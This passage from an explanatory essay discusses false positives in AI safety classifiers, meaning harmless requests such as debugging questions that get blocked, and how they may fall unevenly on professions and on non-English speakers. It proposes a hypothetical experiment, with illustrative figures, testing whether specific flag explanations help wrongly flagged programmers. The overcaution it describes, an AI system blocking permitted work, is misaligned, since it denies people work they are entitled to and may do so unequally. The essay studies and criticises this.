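False positives affect some professions more than others, as they did biologists when Fable 5 went on sale. They also disproportionately affect people who defend computer networks.

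There is less evidence about language and dialect. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues studied offensive-language classifiers trained on widely used collections of labeled posts. The classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. They learned this kind of mistake from the people who labeled the training data. The result may not apply to safety classifiers, which detect different things, but they also learn from labeled examples.

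The published rates for Anthropic's safety classifiers cited earlier are not broken down by language or dialect. A provider could measure the difference between two languages fairly cheaply by having professionals translate 1,000 harmless debugging questions from English into Portuguese and running both sets. If the system flagged 30 of the English questions and 70 of the Portuguese ones, Portuguese speakers would be flagged more than twice as often for asking the same things.

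Explanations and appeals could widen such a gap. People who write comfortably in English can reword a request in several ways or argue with the provider's staff, while people who don't may get more false flags and have more trouble contesting each one. Fixing the classifier would help the second group more than a longer notice would.

### An experiment with three notices

To test whether a more specific reason helps people who were wrongly flagged, a provider would have to separate the value of the information from the comfort of getting any explanation. Suppose it recruits 1,200 programmers, randomly assigns them to three equal groups, and gives each a harmless repair job known to trigger the cyber classifier. The first group sees only the category, "cyber". The second also gets a true but general description of how the classifier works. The third gets a text of the same length that identifies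 passages the provider has confirmed by experiment contributed to the flag.

The second group matters most because it serves as the placebo group without requiring the provider to lie. If the third group did better than the first but no better than the second, the specific reason would have added no benefit.

The main measure would be how many programmers complete a correct repair within an hour. To test understanding, the researchers would show participants several edited requests and ask which ones would pass. To test whether the notices help people challenge decisions, they would let participants appeal to reviewers who don't know which notice each person received. Some extra requests should contain material the provider was right to block, so that the researchers can see whether a specific notice helps people win only the appeals they should win. To test trust, they would record who checks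 the weaker model's answer before using it.

The results might look like this:

| Notice | Correct repair within an hour | Average satisfaction, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Category only | 40% | 2.1 |
| Category and general description | 42% | 3.0 |
| Category and specific passages | 55% | 3.1 |

The notice with the specific reason helped 13 percentage points more people make repairs than the one with the general description. With 400 people in each group, the true difference is probably between about 6 and 20 points. A provider that measured only satisfaction would miss this difference and conclude that the general description was nearly as good.

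The provider should also recruit enough people who work in a second language that it can report their results separately. If the specific notice raised the rate of correct repairs from 45% to 60% among native English speakers but only from 30% to 32% among second-language speakers, the provider should next test the same notice in each person's own language.
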